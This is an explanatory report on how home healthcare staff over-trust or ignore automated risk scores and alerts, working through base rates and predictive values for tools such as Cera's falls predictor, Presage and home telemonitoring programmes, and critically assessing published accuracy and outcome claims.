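# Over-trust in automated risk scores and alerts in home healthcare

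## How risk scores and alerts are used in home healthcare, and how trust in them goes wrong

Home healthcare is nursing, therapy or personal care in the patient's home, usually in short visits with long gaps between them. About 2.7 million people in traditional Medicare, the US federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, received it in 2024, and more than 12,000 agencies had Medicare certification to provide it. These figures come from *Home health care services* (2026), a chapter in the yearly report of MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payment.

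Agency staff are away from the patient's home for most of the week, so some agencies use software to estimate which patients are at risk of events such as a hospital admission. The software produces a risk score, a number or category that gives a patient's estimated chance of an event within a set period. It sends an alert when a score or a measurement crosses a chosen value, called the threshold. The alert often goes to a care manager, the nurse, coordinator or case manager who decides remotely which patients get a call, a visit or a referral. Care managers can believe a wrong score or ignore a correct one, and the same person may well make both mistakes.

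### From the home to the dashboard

Suppose a care manager has 80 patients and a dashboard that ranks them by estimated risk of going to hospital. Today she has time for perhaps ten calls and can bring forward one or two visits. She will focus on the patients at the top of the list and won't think about those in the bottom half unless somebody calls about them.

She has little other information about the patient. MedPAC reports that Medicare patients received an average of 8.3 in-person visits per 30 days in 2024, or about two a week, counting nurses, therapists and aides together. If each visit lasts about half an hour, staff see the patient for about one of the week's 168 hours. Visits per full 30-day period fell by 18% between 2019 and 2024, so the gaps between visits have grown.

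Besides ranked lists, staff may see predictions in pop-up alerts or passive displays, both described in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a 2026 review. Pop-ups, which users must acknowledge before continuing, get a quick response but wear people out if the alert threshold is too low. Passive displays, which staff consult when they like, don't interrupt anyone but are easy to overlook.

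The data behind the score come from several sources, all of them patchy. HCHB's *Healthcare AI trends in 2026 for home health and hospice* (2026), a software vendor's account, lists diagnoses, medications, vital signs and OASIS, the standard assessment that Medicare requires of home health agencies. OASIS includes living environment, support at home, cognition and daily functioning, according to *Match Rates Between Home Health Assessment and Medicare Claims Data*. But the assessment can be out of date, because federal regulations in the eCFR require agencies to update it only in the last five days of every 60-day period, or sooner after events such as a major change in the patient's health or a return from hospital. Medicare also uses the functional ratings to set payment, and MedPAC doubts their validity for that reason.

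Risk scores that draw only on structured fields miss much of what nurses notice. For *Documentation of hospitalization risk factors in electronic health records (EHRs)*, Hobensack, Ojo and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 home healthcare clinicians, who named 79 risk factors for deterioration and said that most of them are recorded in free-text notes. These notes can also be late. In *Impact of Home Care Admission Nurses' Goals on Electronic Health Record Documentation*, Yang, Bass and colleagues found that nurses relied on memory aids to complete their records after leaving the patient's home.

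Aides, who help with washing, dressing and meals, see some patients far more often than nurses do and may spot a change first. Manatt's *Elevating Home Health and Home Care Workers to Advance Value Based Care* describes a six-month study in New York City of Stop and Watch Plus, a tool for passing such observations to the rest of the care team. Home devices such as scales and blood pressure cuffs could provide readings between visits, but only 0.1% of traditional Medicare's 30-day home health periods included remote monitoring in 2024.

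A wrong risk score is harder to catch in home care than on a hospital ward, where nurses can walk to the bed, repeat a measurement and ask a colleague. Community nurses often work alone with little immediate access to specialists, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Home-Care and Community Nursing*, and the care manager is one step further from the patient. With two visits a week, a mistaken "low risk" rating can go unchecked for three or four days until the next visit.

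Predicting deterioration is hard even on hospital wards, where data are richer than in home care. According to *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, the warning scores commonly used on adult wards often detect fewer than a quarter of deteriorations, partly because records are late and inconsistent. The comparison is loose because ward scores predict events hours ahead and home scores usually predict them weeks ahead, but it gives no reason to expect scores based on sparser data to do better.

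### What the numbers mean

Suppose an agency scores 1,000 patients and waits a month to see who goes to hospital. The counts are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for any tool.

| | Went to hospital | Stayed at home | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is how common the event is among the patients scored, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Sensitivity, which some papers call recall, is the share of patients who had the event whom the tool flagged, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom the tool did not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. A care manager looking at an alert needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that the event followed, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. About seven in ten alerts are therefore false, even with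 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

An alert is less likely to be right when the event it predicts is rarer. In the textbook breast cancer screening example used in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), the sensitivity and specificity are the same but the base rate is 1%, and only about 7% of women who test positive have cancer. Physicians often get this figure wrong, and some give the sensitivity when asked for the predictive value. A care manager who hears that a tool "catches 80% of hospitalisations" could easily conclude that an alert is 80% likely to be right.

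Lowering the threshold catches more of the 50 but adds to the 95 false alerts, and raising it does the reverse. Vendors and researchers often sum up performance across all thresholds in one number, the AUC, which is the chance that the tool ranks a random patient who has the event above a random patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The ward scores mentioned above have AUCs from 0.62 to 0.78. The AUC does not show how many alerts will be false at the threshold an agency has picked, or whether the tool is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 20% of patients given a 20% risk have the event.

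### Acting on a wrong alert, and missing what the tool missed

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output more weight than it deserves and to discount evidence against it. In *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) attribute it to a preference for the least mental effort and report that it grows with workload. In a summary of the human research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result: errors of commission, when people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, when they overlook a problem because the aid did not flag it.

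In home care, an error of commission might begin when a man with heart failure steps on his connected scale in a heavy coat and boots. The software registers a sudden weight gain, which can mean fluid build-up, and sends an alert. He tells the care manager on the phone that he feels fine and is breathing normally. She sends him to the emergency department anyway, though nothing is wrong, and he waits there most of the day and goes home exhausted.

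An error of omission might involve a woman whose low risk score is based on a five-week-old assessment. She has since stopped eating, and her aide mentioned it in a note on Tuesday. The care manager had planned to call her on Wednesday, but sees her near the bottom of the list and calls somebody else instead. By Friday the woman is in hospital with dehydration. This kind of error is harder to detect than an error of commission because the record doesn't show that a planned call was never made.

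### Ignoring the alerts while trusting the silence

Alert fatigue is declining attention to alerts after many that were false or needed no action. Research on alarms suggests that this fatigue does not make staff sceptical of the tool in general, so it can occur alongside over-trust.

Designers usually set alarm thresholds low because they fear missing an event more than raising a false alarm. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that most alarms then turn out to be false, and operators respond more slowly and less often, which is called the "cry wolf" effect. Timing also affects whether people respond. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared just as they opened a chart for some other purpose.

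Human-factors researchers distinguish compliance, which is responding to an alarm, from reliance, which is relaxing when there is none. Drnec and colleagues report that false alarms mainly reduce compliance, while reliance falls when people see the system fail to raise an alarm it should have raised. In the table, 95 of 135 alerts are false, so the care manager learns to discount alerts. Of the 865 patients without a flag, 855 stay at home, so she also learns to assume that patients without a flag are safe, and she is right almost 99% of the time. But the other ten are a fifth of all the patients who go to hospital. She may not hear about them until days later, or may put their admissions down to the course of the illness, so she rarely gets feedback she can use to correct that assumption. Much of this research comes from laboratory tasks and control rooms. Applying it to home care is an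 inference, but a plausible one because it takes so long for anyone to notice a miss.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the standard rule from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a real signal from noise. A person with an alarm system should keep using her own evidence, but require less of it to act after an alarm and more when there is no alarm. The strength of evidence she needs is the odds against the event, multiplied by the loss from acting needlessly and divided by the benefit of acting when needed.

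In the table, the odds against a hospital admission are 19 to 1 before anyone looks at the tool, about 2.4 to 1 after an alert and 85.5 to 1 when there is no alert. Suppose the benefit of a needed call is 20 times the loss from a needless one. After an alert, she should call unless what else she knows is at least about eight times likelier in a stable patient than in a deteriorating one (20 divided by 2.4). Without an alert, she can skip the call if she has heard nothing else, but she should call if she has news that is more than about 4.3 times likelier in a deteriorating patient than in a stable one (85.5 divided by 20). An aide's report that a patient has stopped eating could well justify a call, provided the score doesn't already include that information.

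This is roughly what researchers, who use the word "reliance" more broadly, call appropriate reliance. It means following the tool when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. von Felten and colleagues use a scheme that compares a person's judgement before and after seeing the advice. Dropping a correct judgement for bad advice is over-reliance. Keeping a wrong judgement despite good advice is also a failure, and a care manager who ignores every alert will often make that mistake. When the first judgement and the advice agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the tool.

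Appropriate reliance is hard to measure in an agency because care managers seldom write down their own view before they open the dashboard. Counting overrides, the decisions to depart from what the tool recommends, doesn't measure it reliably either. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a sound clinical decision. A low override rate could just as easily mean that nobody is checking the recommendations as that staff are relying on them appropriately.

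### How common the tools are, and how good the evidence is

Nobody seems to have a good count of agencies that use clinical risk scores, because the surveys cover AI in general. The highest figure comes from AxisCare's *The State of AI for Home Care Agencies*, which a software company sponsored. Of the 403 American agency leaders who answered in May 2026, 87% said they were using AI. Only 63% placed their agency at the piloting stage or beyond, so many of the 87% must still have been evaluating it. The most common tools were general chatbots such as ChatGPT, at 68%.

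Other surveys found lower figures. A poll by the software firm HHAeXchange, which HIT Consultant reported in 2026, found that 57.1% of providers were using, testing or evaluating AI, mostly for scheduling, compliance and claims. The *2026 Industry Growth Insights Report* from Axxess, another vendor, surveyed more than 100 professionals and found that fewer than one in four organisations had made AI-specific investments.

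Hospitals are further along, though the available figure covers only predictive AI. In the United States, 71% of hospitals used it in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier, according to ASTP, the federal office for health technology policy. Even large home care providers are still building their tools. Home Health Care News reported that CommonSpirit Health at Home, which had over 16,000 patients in 15 states, was developing "triggers" in patient records and AI tools to flag people who may qualify for home health or hospice.

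The research base is small. Wang and colleagues conducted a scoping review, which maps the existing studies without pooling their results. They searched for work published between January 2020 and May 2026, found 3,254 records and included 16 studies, six of which concerned remote monitoring or risk prediction. Most of the 16 developed or tested a model, and few followed one into routine care. Few tested a tool on patients from a place or period other than the one it was built on, which is known as external validation. The reviewers did not formally appraise the quality of the studies, so inclusion does not mean a study was sound. They conclude that the findings "do not support broad claims of routine clinical effectiveness".

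Individual studies show why an agency should be wary of high performance figures. A Turkish system for monitoring breathing exercises was 100% accurate in a test on 250 simulated patients. A South Korean model that predicts diabetes from home nursing notes had an AUC of 0.985, but according to the review it may be overfitted, meaning that it fits quirks of its training data. When researchers tested two existing mental health models on a new population of 69 Brazilian adults, the AUCs were 0.78 for depression and 0.63 for anxiety. These tools do different jobs, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the lowest figures came from the test most similar to an agency buying a model built elsewhere and using it on its own patients.

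In a Canadian survey included in the review, many of the 228 community health nurses worried about their professional accountability if they accepted a wrong AI recommendation or dismissed a correct one. None of the review's 16 studies was designed to measure how often either error happens, and the evidence on that comes mostly from hospitals and simulations.

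## Predictions from care workers' visit reports in England and France

Two companies have built tools that turn what home care workers notice on their visits into alerts. Cera, a large British home care provider, employs the carers and develops the software. Presage, a French start-up, supplies software to other organisations' home care services. With both tools, a worker fills in a short form on a phone and an algorithm scores the answers. Most of the clients get help with washing, meals and housework rather than skilled nursing, so the figures may not apply to patients who have just come home from hospital.

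The Presage studies give counts of alerts and emergencies, so readers can calculate how often an alert was right. Cera has published only percentages for its predictions.

### Cera's falls tool and what 83% means

When Cera launched its fall prediction tool in August 2023, the company said the tool predicted falls up to a week ahead with 83% accuracy. According to Digital Health's *Cera launches new Fall Prediction AI with 83% accuracy* (2023), the tool bases its predictions on signs that carers enter in an app, such as poor sleep or a change in mood.

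*Developing and Applying Predictive Models to Identify Patients at Increased Risk* (Heger, Windle and colleagues, 2024), a conference abstract by Cera staff, describes the model more fully. The model uses age and other demographics, health conditions, medication, lifestyle and the nine items of a falls assessment. The data come from care plans, daily visit reports and electronic medication records. The abstract repeats the 83% figure and adds a recall (sensitivity) of 61%, so the tool missed about four falls in ten. It does not report how common falls were in the test data, how many clients the tool was tested on or what share of them it flagged.

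The 83% accuracy means very little without the base rate. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that turn out right, including predictions that nothing will happen. When an event is rare, nearly all the correct predictions are that it won't happen.

Assume that 20 of every 1,000 clients fall in a given week. This 2% rate is an assumption and not Cera's figure, though it is a plausible one. Around half of people aged 80 and over fall at least once a year, according to NHS England's *Nationwide roll out of artificial intelligence tool that predicts falls and viruses*, a March 2025 announcement about Cera's software. That works out at a little over 1% a week, and people who need home care are frailer than most. With 83% accuracy and 61% recall, the week would look like this:

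| | Fell | Did not fall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 162 | 174 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 818 | 826 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The tool is right about 830 clients, which gives the 83% accuracy. But only 12 of the 174 clients it flags (7%) go on to fall. A tool that never predicted a fall would be useless, but it would be right about 980 clients (98%).

Cera's tool would still be of some use in this example. A flagged client is about seven times as likely to fall as an unflagged one (7% against 1%). If a branch had time to review 174 care plans, reviewing those of the flagged clients would reach 12 of the 20 people about to fall, while choosing clients at random would reach three or four.

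The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. *Impact of Predictive Modelling and Application of Preventative Measures* (Heger, Windle and colleagues, 2024), Cera's other abstract from the same conference, puts the chance of a fall in any given week at up to 6% for clients in the moderate and high-risk categories. If 6% of clients fell each week, 20% of alerts would be right, and the tool that never predicts a fall would be 94% accurate.

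### From 83% to 97%

In its announcement, NHS England said the tool was 97% accurate, produced up to 5,000 high-risk alerts a day and cut hospitalisations by up to 70%. By then staff were using it in more than 2 million home care visits a month, across more than two-thirds of England's integrated care systems, the regional partnerships that plan health and care.

The announcement gives no study, test population or time window for the 97%, and the figure is in neither of the 2024 abstracts. Cera may have improved the model, raised the threshold or changed how it counts, any of which could explain the change from 83% to 97%. It does not appear to have published anything that shows which it was.

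Even if the 97% accuracy figure is correct, a care manager can't work out from it how many alerts will be right. With 20 falls per 1,000 clients, 97% accuracy means 30 wrong predictions. If the tool caught every fall, all 30 errors would be false alerts, and 20 of its 50 alerts (40%) would be right. If it missed every fall, 20 of the errors would be missed falls and the other ten would be false alerts, so none of its alerts would be right.

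Digital Health's *Cera AI-led social care forecast to save NHS £1bn a year* cited a study by Faculty, a data science company that works with Cera, as finding a reduction in hospitalisations of "at least 52%, and up to 70%". It said the study was published in Sage Journals in December 2022. The paper that best fits this description is Windle, Alam and colleagues (2023), *A Retrospective Cohort Study Evaluating the Association Between Implementation of a Digital Care Plan and Hospitalisation Rates*. It found a smaller reduction and did not test predictions.

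Windle and colleagues compared two groups of new clients during their first 30 days with Cera, one that joined before the company introduced digital care plans and one that joined afterwards. Of the 392 earlier clients, 55 went to hospital (14.0%), against 23 of the 297 later ones (7.7%), a relative fall of 45%. Cera learned of hospital stays from carers, clients, families and branch staff, so some may have gone unrecorded. The study had no group that went without the care plans over the same period, so other changes between the two periods could have contributed to the fall. A simple test on these counts gives a P value of about .01, weaker than the abstract's "<.001", though the researchers may have used another method. They suggest that adding prediction could increase the benefit, so the study fairly clearly did not measure the effect of prediction.

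Faculty's *Halving hospitalisations and keeping people well at home with AI* says the hospitalisation tool predicts 80% of admissions up to a week ahead, is 2.6 times more accurate than clinicians and has helped to halve hospitalisations. It adds that a leading medical journal published the results after independent review, but does not name the journal. The abstract of the care plan study contains neither the 80% figure nor the comparison with clinicians. The 80% figure had already appeared in October 2023 in Digital Health's *Cera to save the NHS £100m by delivering five million home care* (2023). It is a sensitivity, which is hard to judge without the number of alerts, because flagging 80% of clients at random would also catch about 80% of admissions.

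The least plausible figure in NHS England's announcement is that the tool prevents as many as 2,000 falls and hospital admissions each day. At least 40% of the 5,000 daily alerts would have to be right, even if staff averted the event after every correct alert. Cera also has too few clients for that figure to be possible. The pilot abstract gives its whole population as 16,000 patients, which fits 2 million visits a month at about four visits each per day. If all 16,000 had a 6% weekly risk of falling, about 137 would fall each day. Admissions at the 14% monthly rate found before the digital care plans would add about 75. The total of about 212 events a day without the tool is roughly a ninth of the number it is said to prevent.

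Cera had earlier claimed a much lower figure of at least 233 emergency admissions prevented each month, or about eight a day, according to Digital Health. The 2,000 figure may be a projection for a much larger population, but the announcement does not describe it as a projection.

### The company's case

Some of Cera's arguments still hold. Its carers already visit clients at home, so collecting their observations adds little cost. Faculty describes nurses working down a ranked list and arranging GP phone calls, district nurse visits or medication reviews by a pharmacist. None of these does much harm to a client who turns out to be well. If a false alert leads only to a phone call, a tool whose alerts are right 7% of the time can be worth having. The company also says that its software supports staff and does not replace them.

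Cera also tested falls alerts in practice, in a six-week pilot that Heger and colleagues describe. Branch staff at ten sites received daily alerts for 614 patients, reviewed care plans promptly and added tasks aimed at preventing falls. Falls dropped by 20% from the period before. This is better evidence for the alerts than the care plan study provides, because the alerts were at least part of what changed. But the pilot had no control group, and its results don't separate the effect of the predictions from the effect of the extra attention. Reviewing the care plans of 614 frail people might reduce falls regardless of how staff chose whom to review first.

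In 2026, Cera's founder, Ben Maruthappu, was still citing the 20% in Asian Voice's *How AI is helping healthcare predict problems before they become emergencies*, along with a reduction of more than half in avoidable hospitalisations. Cera also says it has saved the NHS and government over £1bn in total. City AM's *AI home care saves NHS and government over £1bn* attributes that figure to Faculty, which is not a disinterested source because it worked on the hospitalisation tool.

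### Presage: 405 alerts and 46 emergency visits

Presage's tool began with a study of 301 people aged 75 and over at six French home care services. Veyron, Friocourt and colleagues (2019), in *Home care aides’ observations and machine learning algorithms*, asked aides to answer 27 simple questions after each visit. Nine of the answers helped predict emergency department visits. Two concern daily life (whether the person can move about the home and has prepared a meal), four concern symptoms (fever, pain, trouble breathing and a fall), and three concern whether the person communicates little, seems sad or has no contact with family or friends.

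The seven-day model had an AUC of 0.70, with 36% sensitivity, 98% specificity and a positive predictive value of 21%. The test sample contained only ten emergency visits, so catching one more or one fewer would have changed sensitivity by ten percentage points.

*Real-world Implementation of an eHealth System Based on Artificial Intelligence* (Belmin, Villani and colleagues, 2022) reports a later, larger test in ordinary practice. The test followed 206 people, with an average age of about 85, at services in Marseille, Versailles and Dinan. Their aides answered 23 yes-or-no questions, and the algorithm predicted emergency visits over the next 14 days. The table below is based on the trial's counts.

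| | Emergency visit within 14 days | No emergency visit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 38 | 367 | 405 |
| No alert | 8 | 2,243 | 2,251 |
| Total | 46 | 2,610 | 2,656 |

The rows show counts of home visits with a completed report, not people. Alerts came before 38 of the 46 emergency visits, a sensitivity of 83%. No alert followed 2,243 of the 2,610 uneventful home visits, a specificity of 86%. Of the 405 alerts, 38 came before an emergency visit, a positive predictive value of 9.4%, or roughly one in eleven.

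The paper's table lists 18.5% beside the 38 and 81.5% beside the 367, but these percentages do not match the counts. The paper's text correctly gives 9.4% for the 38. A manager who read only the table would think the alerts were about twice as reliable as they were.

These real counts show the same problem with accuracy as the invented week of falls. The tool was right for 2,281 of 2,656 home visits (86%), but a tool that never sent an alert would have been right for 98%. Belmin and colleagues call the accuracy "very good" and false positives "extremely rare", although 367 of the trial's 405 alerts were false.

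The 9.4% may understate how often the alerts were right. If a nurse responds to an alert and the client stays out of hospital, the alert appears in the table as one with no emergency visit. A rough check is to look only at the 274 alerts after which staff arranged no health intervention. Emergency visits followed 36 of those, or 13%. That is higher than 9.4%, but almost seven in eight of these alerts still had no emergency visit after them.

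The value of an alert also changed with the setting. *Postimplementation Evaluation in Assisted Living Facilities of an eHealth Medical Device*, by Veyron, Deparis and colleagues, covers 118 residents of seven French assisted living facilities in 2022. The tool sent 92 alerts after 1,789 reports, and 29 of the 38 emergency hospitalisations had an alert in the 14 days before. About 32% of the alerts were therefore right, over three times the share in the home care trial. Sensitivity was slightly lower than in that trial, at 76%, but the tool sent alerts after only 5% of reports, compared with 15%. The outcomes differ a little, since the assisted living study counted emergency hospitalisations and the home care trial counted all emergency visits. Even so, a service that relied on the assisted living results could badly overrate an alert about somebody living at home.

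### What happened after an alert

In the home care trial, a coordinating nurse at a district centre that helps organise care saw the alerts on screen, along with recent changes in the aides' answers. She called the family caregiver to ask what had changed, then decided whether to warn the client's own nurse or GP of the decline and a possible emergency visit. The client's nurse or GP decided how to respond.

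The coordinating nurses triggered an intervention after 131 of the 405 alerts (32%). At the smallest service, which had 16 clients, they did so after 46 of 47 alerts, compared with about a quarter of alerts at the other two services.

Two emergency visits came after the 131 alerts with an intervention, compared with 36 after the 274 without one. Belmin and colleagues call this difference "very promising", but acknowledge that the trial had no control group and that its design could not establish that the interventions reduced emergency visits.

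Timing alone could produce much of the difference. Suppose an alert appears on Monday afternoon and the client goes to the emergency department that night. Nobody has had time to intervene, so the case counts as an emergency visit without an intervention. If the client had stayed well until Thursday, the GP might have visited, and the case would have counted in the intervention group. The nurses may also have skewed the comparison by skipping the GP when a family was already on its way to hospital, or by calling about clients whose problems a GP could easily treat. The small service supplied over a third of the interventions, so any difference in its clients' health would distort the comparison. The pandemic was also keeping some people away from emergency departments.

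In *PRESAGE CARE* (2023), the Haute Autorité de santé, France's national health authority, opposed early public reimbursement of the tool. Its reviewers noted that 36 of the 38 alerts before an emergency visit had led to no health intervention. They also noted that Presage had set 30% as the lowest acceptable positive predictive value when monitoring its model for deterioration. The trial's value was 9.4%.

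A rollout in Brittany may help explain why so many warnings led to no action. *Prév à Dom*, the project's final report from France's digital health agency, the Agence du Numérique en Santé, records 234 alerts and 69 health interventions set up by six care managers. The managers used the alert console little at first. By the end, three of them were checking it two or three times a week, so an alert could wait a day or more before anyone saw it. Care managers had also previously contacted a GP only once something had clearly gone wrong, such as a hospital stay. The project now expected them to ring a doctor when an algorithm detected a decline that might lead to illness. Some found this hard to get used to, according to the report.

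In the same report, 29% of clients had an emergency visit in 2019, before the tool was used, compared with 21% of the 141 people followed with it. But the first figure covers twelve months and the second covers only September to May. Unless the project team had already adjusted for this, 21% over nine months is equivalent to 28% over a year, almost the same as in 2019.

The only study with a control group, *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of a Machine Learning–Based eHealth System* (Havreng-Théry, Fouchard and colleagues, 2025), is small. It compared 60 people monitored with Presage to 60 similar people receiving usual care at one centre in Brittany. An estimated 16.7% of the Presage group had an emergency hospitalisation, compared with 23.3% of the usual-care group, a difference that chance could easily explain (P=.37). Hospital costs were also lower with Presage, but not significantly, and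 the calculation left out the price of the device.

Fewer people in the monitored group died or moved to a nursing home (4 against 12, P=.03). But the researchers did not assign people to the groups at random, and those who agreed to monitoring may have been in better health or had more support. The conclusion that the tool "reduced unplanned hospitalizations by more than 30%" is stronger than these results support, and the paper calls for a larger randomised trial. Presage has registered a feasibility study for such a trial, *Medical Monitoring of Older Adults Patients After Discharged From Heart Failure Hospitalization*, which the registry lists as not yet enrolling.

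### What to infer from one alert, or from none

In the French trial, the odds against an emergency visit in the next fortnight were about 57 to 1 before a care manager looked at the Presage screen. If the screen showed an alert, the odds were just under 10 to 1, so a visit was much more likely than before but still improbable.

If the benefit of a needed call is 20 times the loss from a needless one, as assumed earlier, an alert justifies a call. Reassuring information could change that, but only if it were at least twice as likely in a stable client as in a deteriorating one. A reassuring visit from a nurse that morning might be enough. The same assumption doesn't apply to sending the client to an emergency department, because a needless trip harms a frail person far more than a needless phone call does. The alert is probably best used to decide whom to call and what to ask about. The answers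 that led to it help with this, since "has fallen" and "seems sad" require different conversations.

When there was no alert, the odds against an emergency visit lengthened to about 280 to 1. The Brittany report puts the reliability of a missing alert at 99.7% and states that the person will not go to hospital. The equivalent figure in the French trial was 99.6%, but 98.3% of all home visits had no emergency visit after them. Reports without an alert were followed by about 4 emergency visits per 1,000, compared with 17 per 1,000 overall. This difference is useful for deciding whom to call first, but a missing alert is a poor reason to dismiss a worried daughter. Her news would justify a call if it were 14 times as likely in a deteriorating client as in a stable one, because that would shorten the odds to 20 to 1.

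The daughter's news counts for less if the score already includes it, for example because an aide ticked "trouble breathing" on Tuesday. If she says the trouble began on Wednesday, after the aide's report, the score doesn't include it. This overlap may also matter for Cera. In *The power of data to keep people well at home*, Faculty describes human intuition as the single best health observation for predicting hospitalisation, which suggests that the score partly reflects the carer's own worry.

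The tool also leaves out some information that staff might assume it uses. According to the Haute Autorité de santé, Presage can record blood pressure, heart rate, temperature and oxygen saturation at the prescriber's request, but the algorithm uses none of them. A client's dangerously low oxygen reading could therefore be recorded without triggering an alert.

A missing alert does not always mean that the algorithm has assessed the client recently. In the home care trial, aides completed reports for only 56% of visits, or about one report per client every three weeks, although the tool predicts two weeks ahead. In the assisted living study, 7 of the 27 trained care workers used the app regularly. Presage also withholds alerts when it has too little data, although the coordinating nurse can still see the person's recorded condition and risks. A care manager should check the date of the client's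 last report before being reassured by the lack of an alert.

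## Home monitoring alerts and alert fatigue

Cera's and Presage's tools score what a care worker has noticed. In home monitoring, also called telemonitoring, patients take their own readings with a scale, blood pressure cuff or oxygen sensor, and software compares each reading with a threshold. Many of these programmes make no predictions, but they can send so many alerts that nurses act on few of them and pass over some that matter.

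### One reading, from the cuff to the nurse

Suppose a man with high blood pressure comes in from the garden on a Saturday and measures his pressure without sitting down to rest first. The systolic (upper) figure is 172. His cuff sends the reading through an app to the hospital's software, which issues an alert for any systolic reading of 170 or more. The nurses work office hours, so the alert waits until Monday. A nurse then opens his record, sees that his other readings are all near 145 and closes the alert. This takes her about five minutes.

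The man is invented, but the threshold, the weekend wait and the five minutes come from a hypertension programme at Maasstad Hospital in Rotterdam. The five minutes is an assumption about workload. *Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency* (van Steenkiste and colleagues, 2025) analyses the programme in detail.

His alert was false because he measured his blood pressure incorrectly. A leaflet from Whittington Health, a London NHS trust, tells home monitoring patients to take three readings at least a minute apart and record the lowest. That would probably have kept the 172 reading from reaching the nurse, though recording the lowest can also hide blood pressure that is sometimes high.

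Other false alerts occur when a reading is accurate but the threshold doesn't suit the patient. For three people in the Rotterdam programme, doctors could accept readings outside the usual limits, for example because a patient tolerated blood pressure drugs poorly or had a slow heart rate without symptoms. Adjusting the thresholds for those three people would have prevented 265 alerts in a year.

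A single accurate reading can also mean very little. In *Telehealth*, a study of people doing peritoneal dialysis at home, 53% of 1,195 alerts needed no action, including alerts for one-off abnormal weights and blood pressures. Some alerts repeat what everyone already knows. *Using telehealth to support end of life care in the community* describes patients whose breathlessness scores rise and stay high as their disease progresses, so the alerts continue even when clinicians can't fully correct the symptom.

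### Heart failure patients at a Massachusetts agency

*Contributors to frequent telehealth alerts including false alerts* (Radhakrishnan, Bowles and Zettek-Sumner, 2013) is old, but it is the closest study to ordinary home healthcare. It draws on the records of 168 Medicare patients with heart failure, average age 83, at one agency. The agency set a range for each measurement and monitored about 100 patients a day. When a reading fell outside the range, a nurse first phoned the patient. If the alert was false, she logged it and did nothing more.

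Radhakrishnan and colleagues report that about 3% of alerts were linked to a key medical event, such as an emergency visit or a hospital admission. As with Presage's alerts, some of the other 97% may have prompted care that prevented an event. But 22% of the emergency visits and admissions for heart problems had no alert, which is more worrying for anyone who takes the absence of alerts to mean that a patient is well.

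To find out why false alerts happened, the researchers read nurses' notes on 35 patients chosen because they had many alerts. Poor measurement technique by patients accounted for 54% and inefficiencies at the agency for 37%. These are probably percentages of patients, not alerts, because they match 19 and 13 of the 35. The agency's inefficiencies included unrevised alert ranges and delays in clinical management. If a doctor takes four days to change a prescription, the same high reading can trigger an alert on each of those days. These causes may be less common among patients with fewer alerts.

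Patients with kidney disease, anxiety or an irregular heartbeat had more alerts than others. The companion study, *A Retrospective Study on Patient Characteristics and Telehealth Alerts* (Radhakrishnan, Bowles and colleagues, 2013), counted 99 cardiac events over six months and found that patients with more alerts had higher odds of having one. Repeated alerts were therefore worth a nurse's attention, even though a single alert gave little information.

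Equipment has improved since then, but patients still make mistakes with it. *Evaluation of a New Telemedicine System for Early Detection of Cardiac Instability* (2024) followed 111 people with heart failure for a year. Doctors confirmed worsening heart failure in 28 of the 39 who had an alert. For five of the other 11, the alert came from inaccurate measurements, especially of weight. The system missed no cases, but with only 28 cases, a system that catches 90% would also miss none about one time in 20.

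### What staff do with the alerts

In most programmes, staff record the alert without following it up. *Impact of telemonitoring home care patients with heart failure* (2013), a trial that also included people with chronic lung disease, reported about 153 alerts per patient. Staff took no further action on 82% of them, phoned after 13% and visited after 3%. That was still about 19 phone calls and five home visits per patient.

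*Telehealth Alerts and Nurse Response* (2018) covers the first 90 days of monitoring for 187 American veterans with heart failure. Nearly a quarter of their physical readings fell in the alert range, but fewer than 2.5% of the patients' own health ratings did. Nurses responded in time to 28.7% of alerts on average. The study looked for responses in the medical record, so it would have missed any call that nobody wrote down.

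A low response rate is less alarming if nurses respond to the right alerts, and to some extent they do. *Qualitative Analysis of a Remote Monitoring Intervention for Managing Heart Failure* (2023) reports on a trial with 237 heart failure patients. Clinicians' offices contacted 65% of patients whose alerts came with severe symptoms, such as chest pain or shortness of breath, and 35% of those with milder heart failure symptoms, such as swelling. Over 60% of the alerts concerned patients with no symptoms, who were among the least likely to be contacted. Still, severe symptoms accompanied 8.4% of the more than 3,500 alerts, so roughly 100 alerts with severe symptoms led to no contact.

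### Too many alerts, or too many false ones

Managers tend to use "alert fatigue" for two problems, overload and distrust. A nurse with 60 alerts and time for 20 is overloaded, though she may believe every alert and would answer them all on a quiet day. A nurse who has learned that nine alerts in ten are false may put off the next one even when she has time. Hiring a second nurse helps only with overload. Distrust goes away, if it does, when the alerts become more accurate and staff have had time to notice.

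The evidence for overload is clearest in hospitals. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site, cites a study in which staff who watched heart monitors remotely were significantly slower to recognize serious events when they were responsible for more than 40 patients at a time. Continuous heart traces require far more attention than one weight reading a day, so 40 patients should not be used as a limit for home care.

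Distrust could plausibly explain why nurses in the veterans study responded more often when alerts came on consecutive days. They seem to have treated a single alert as probably false and waited for a second. Overloaded nurses might do the same, so the finding doesn't show whether distrust or workload was the cause. Waiting is fairly sensible in either case, but it delays the response by a day when the first alert was right.

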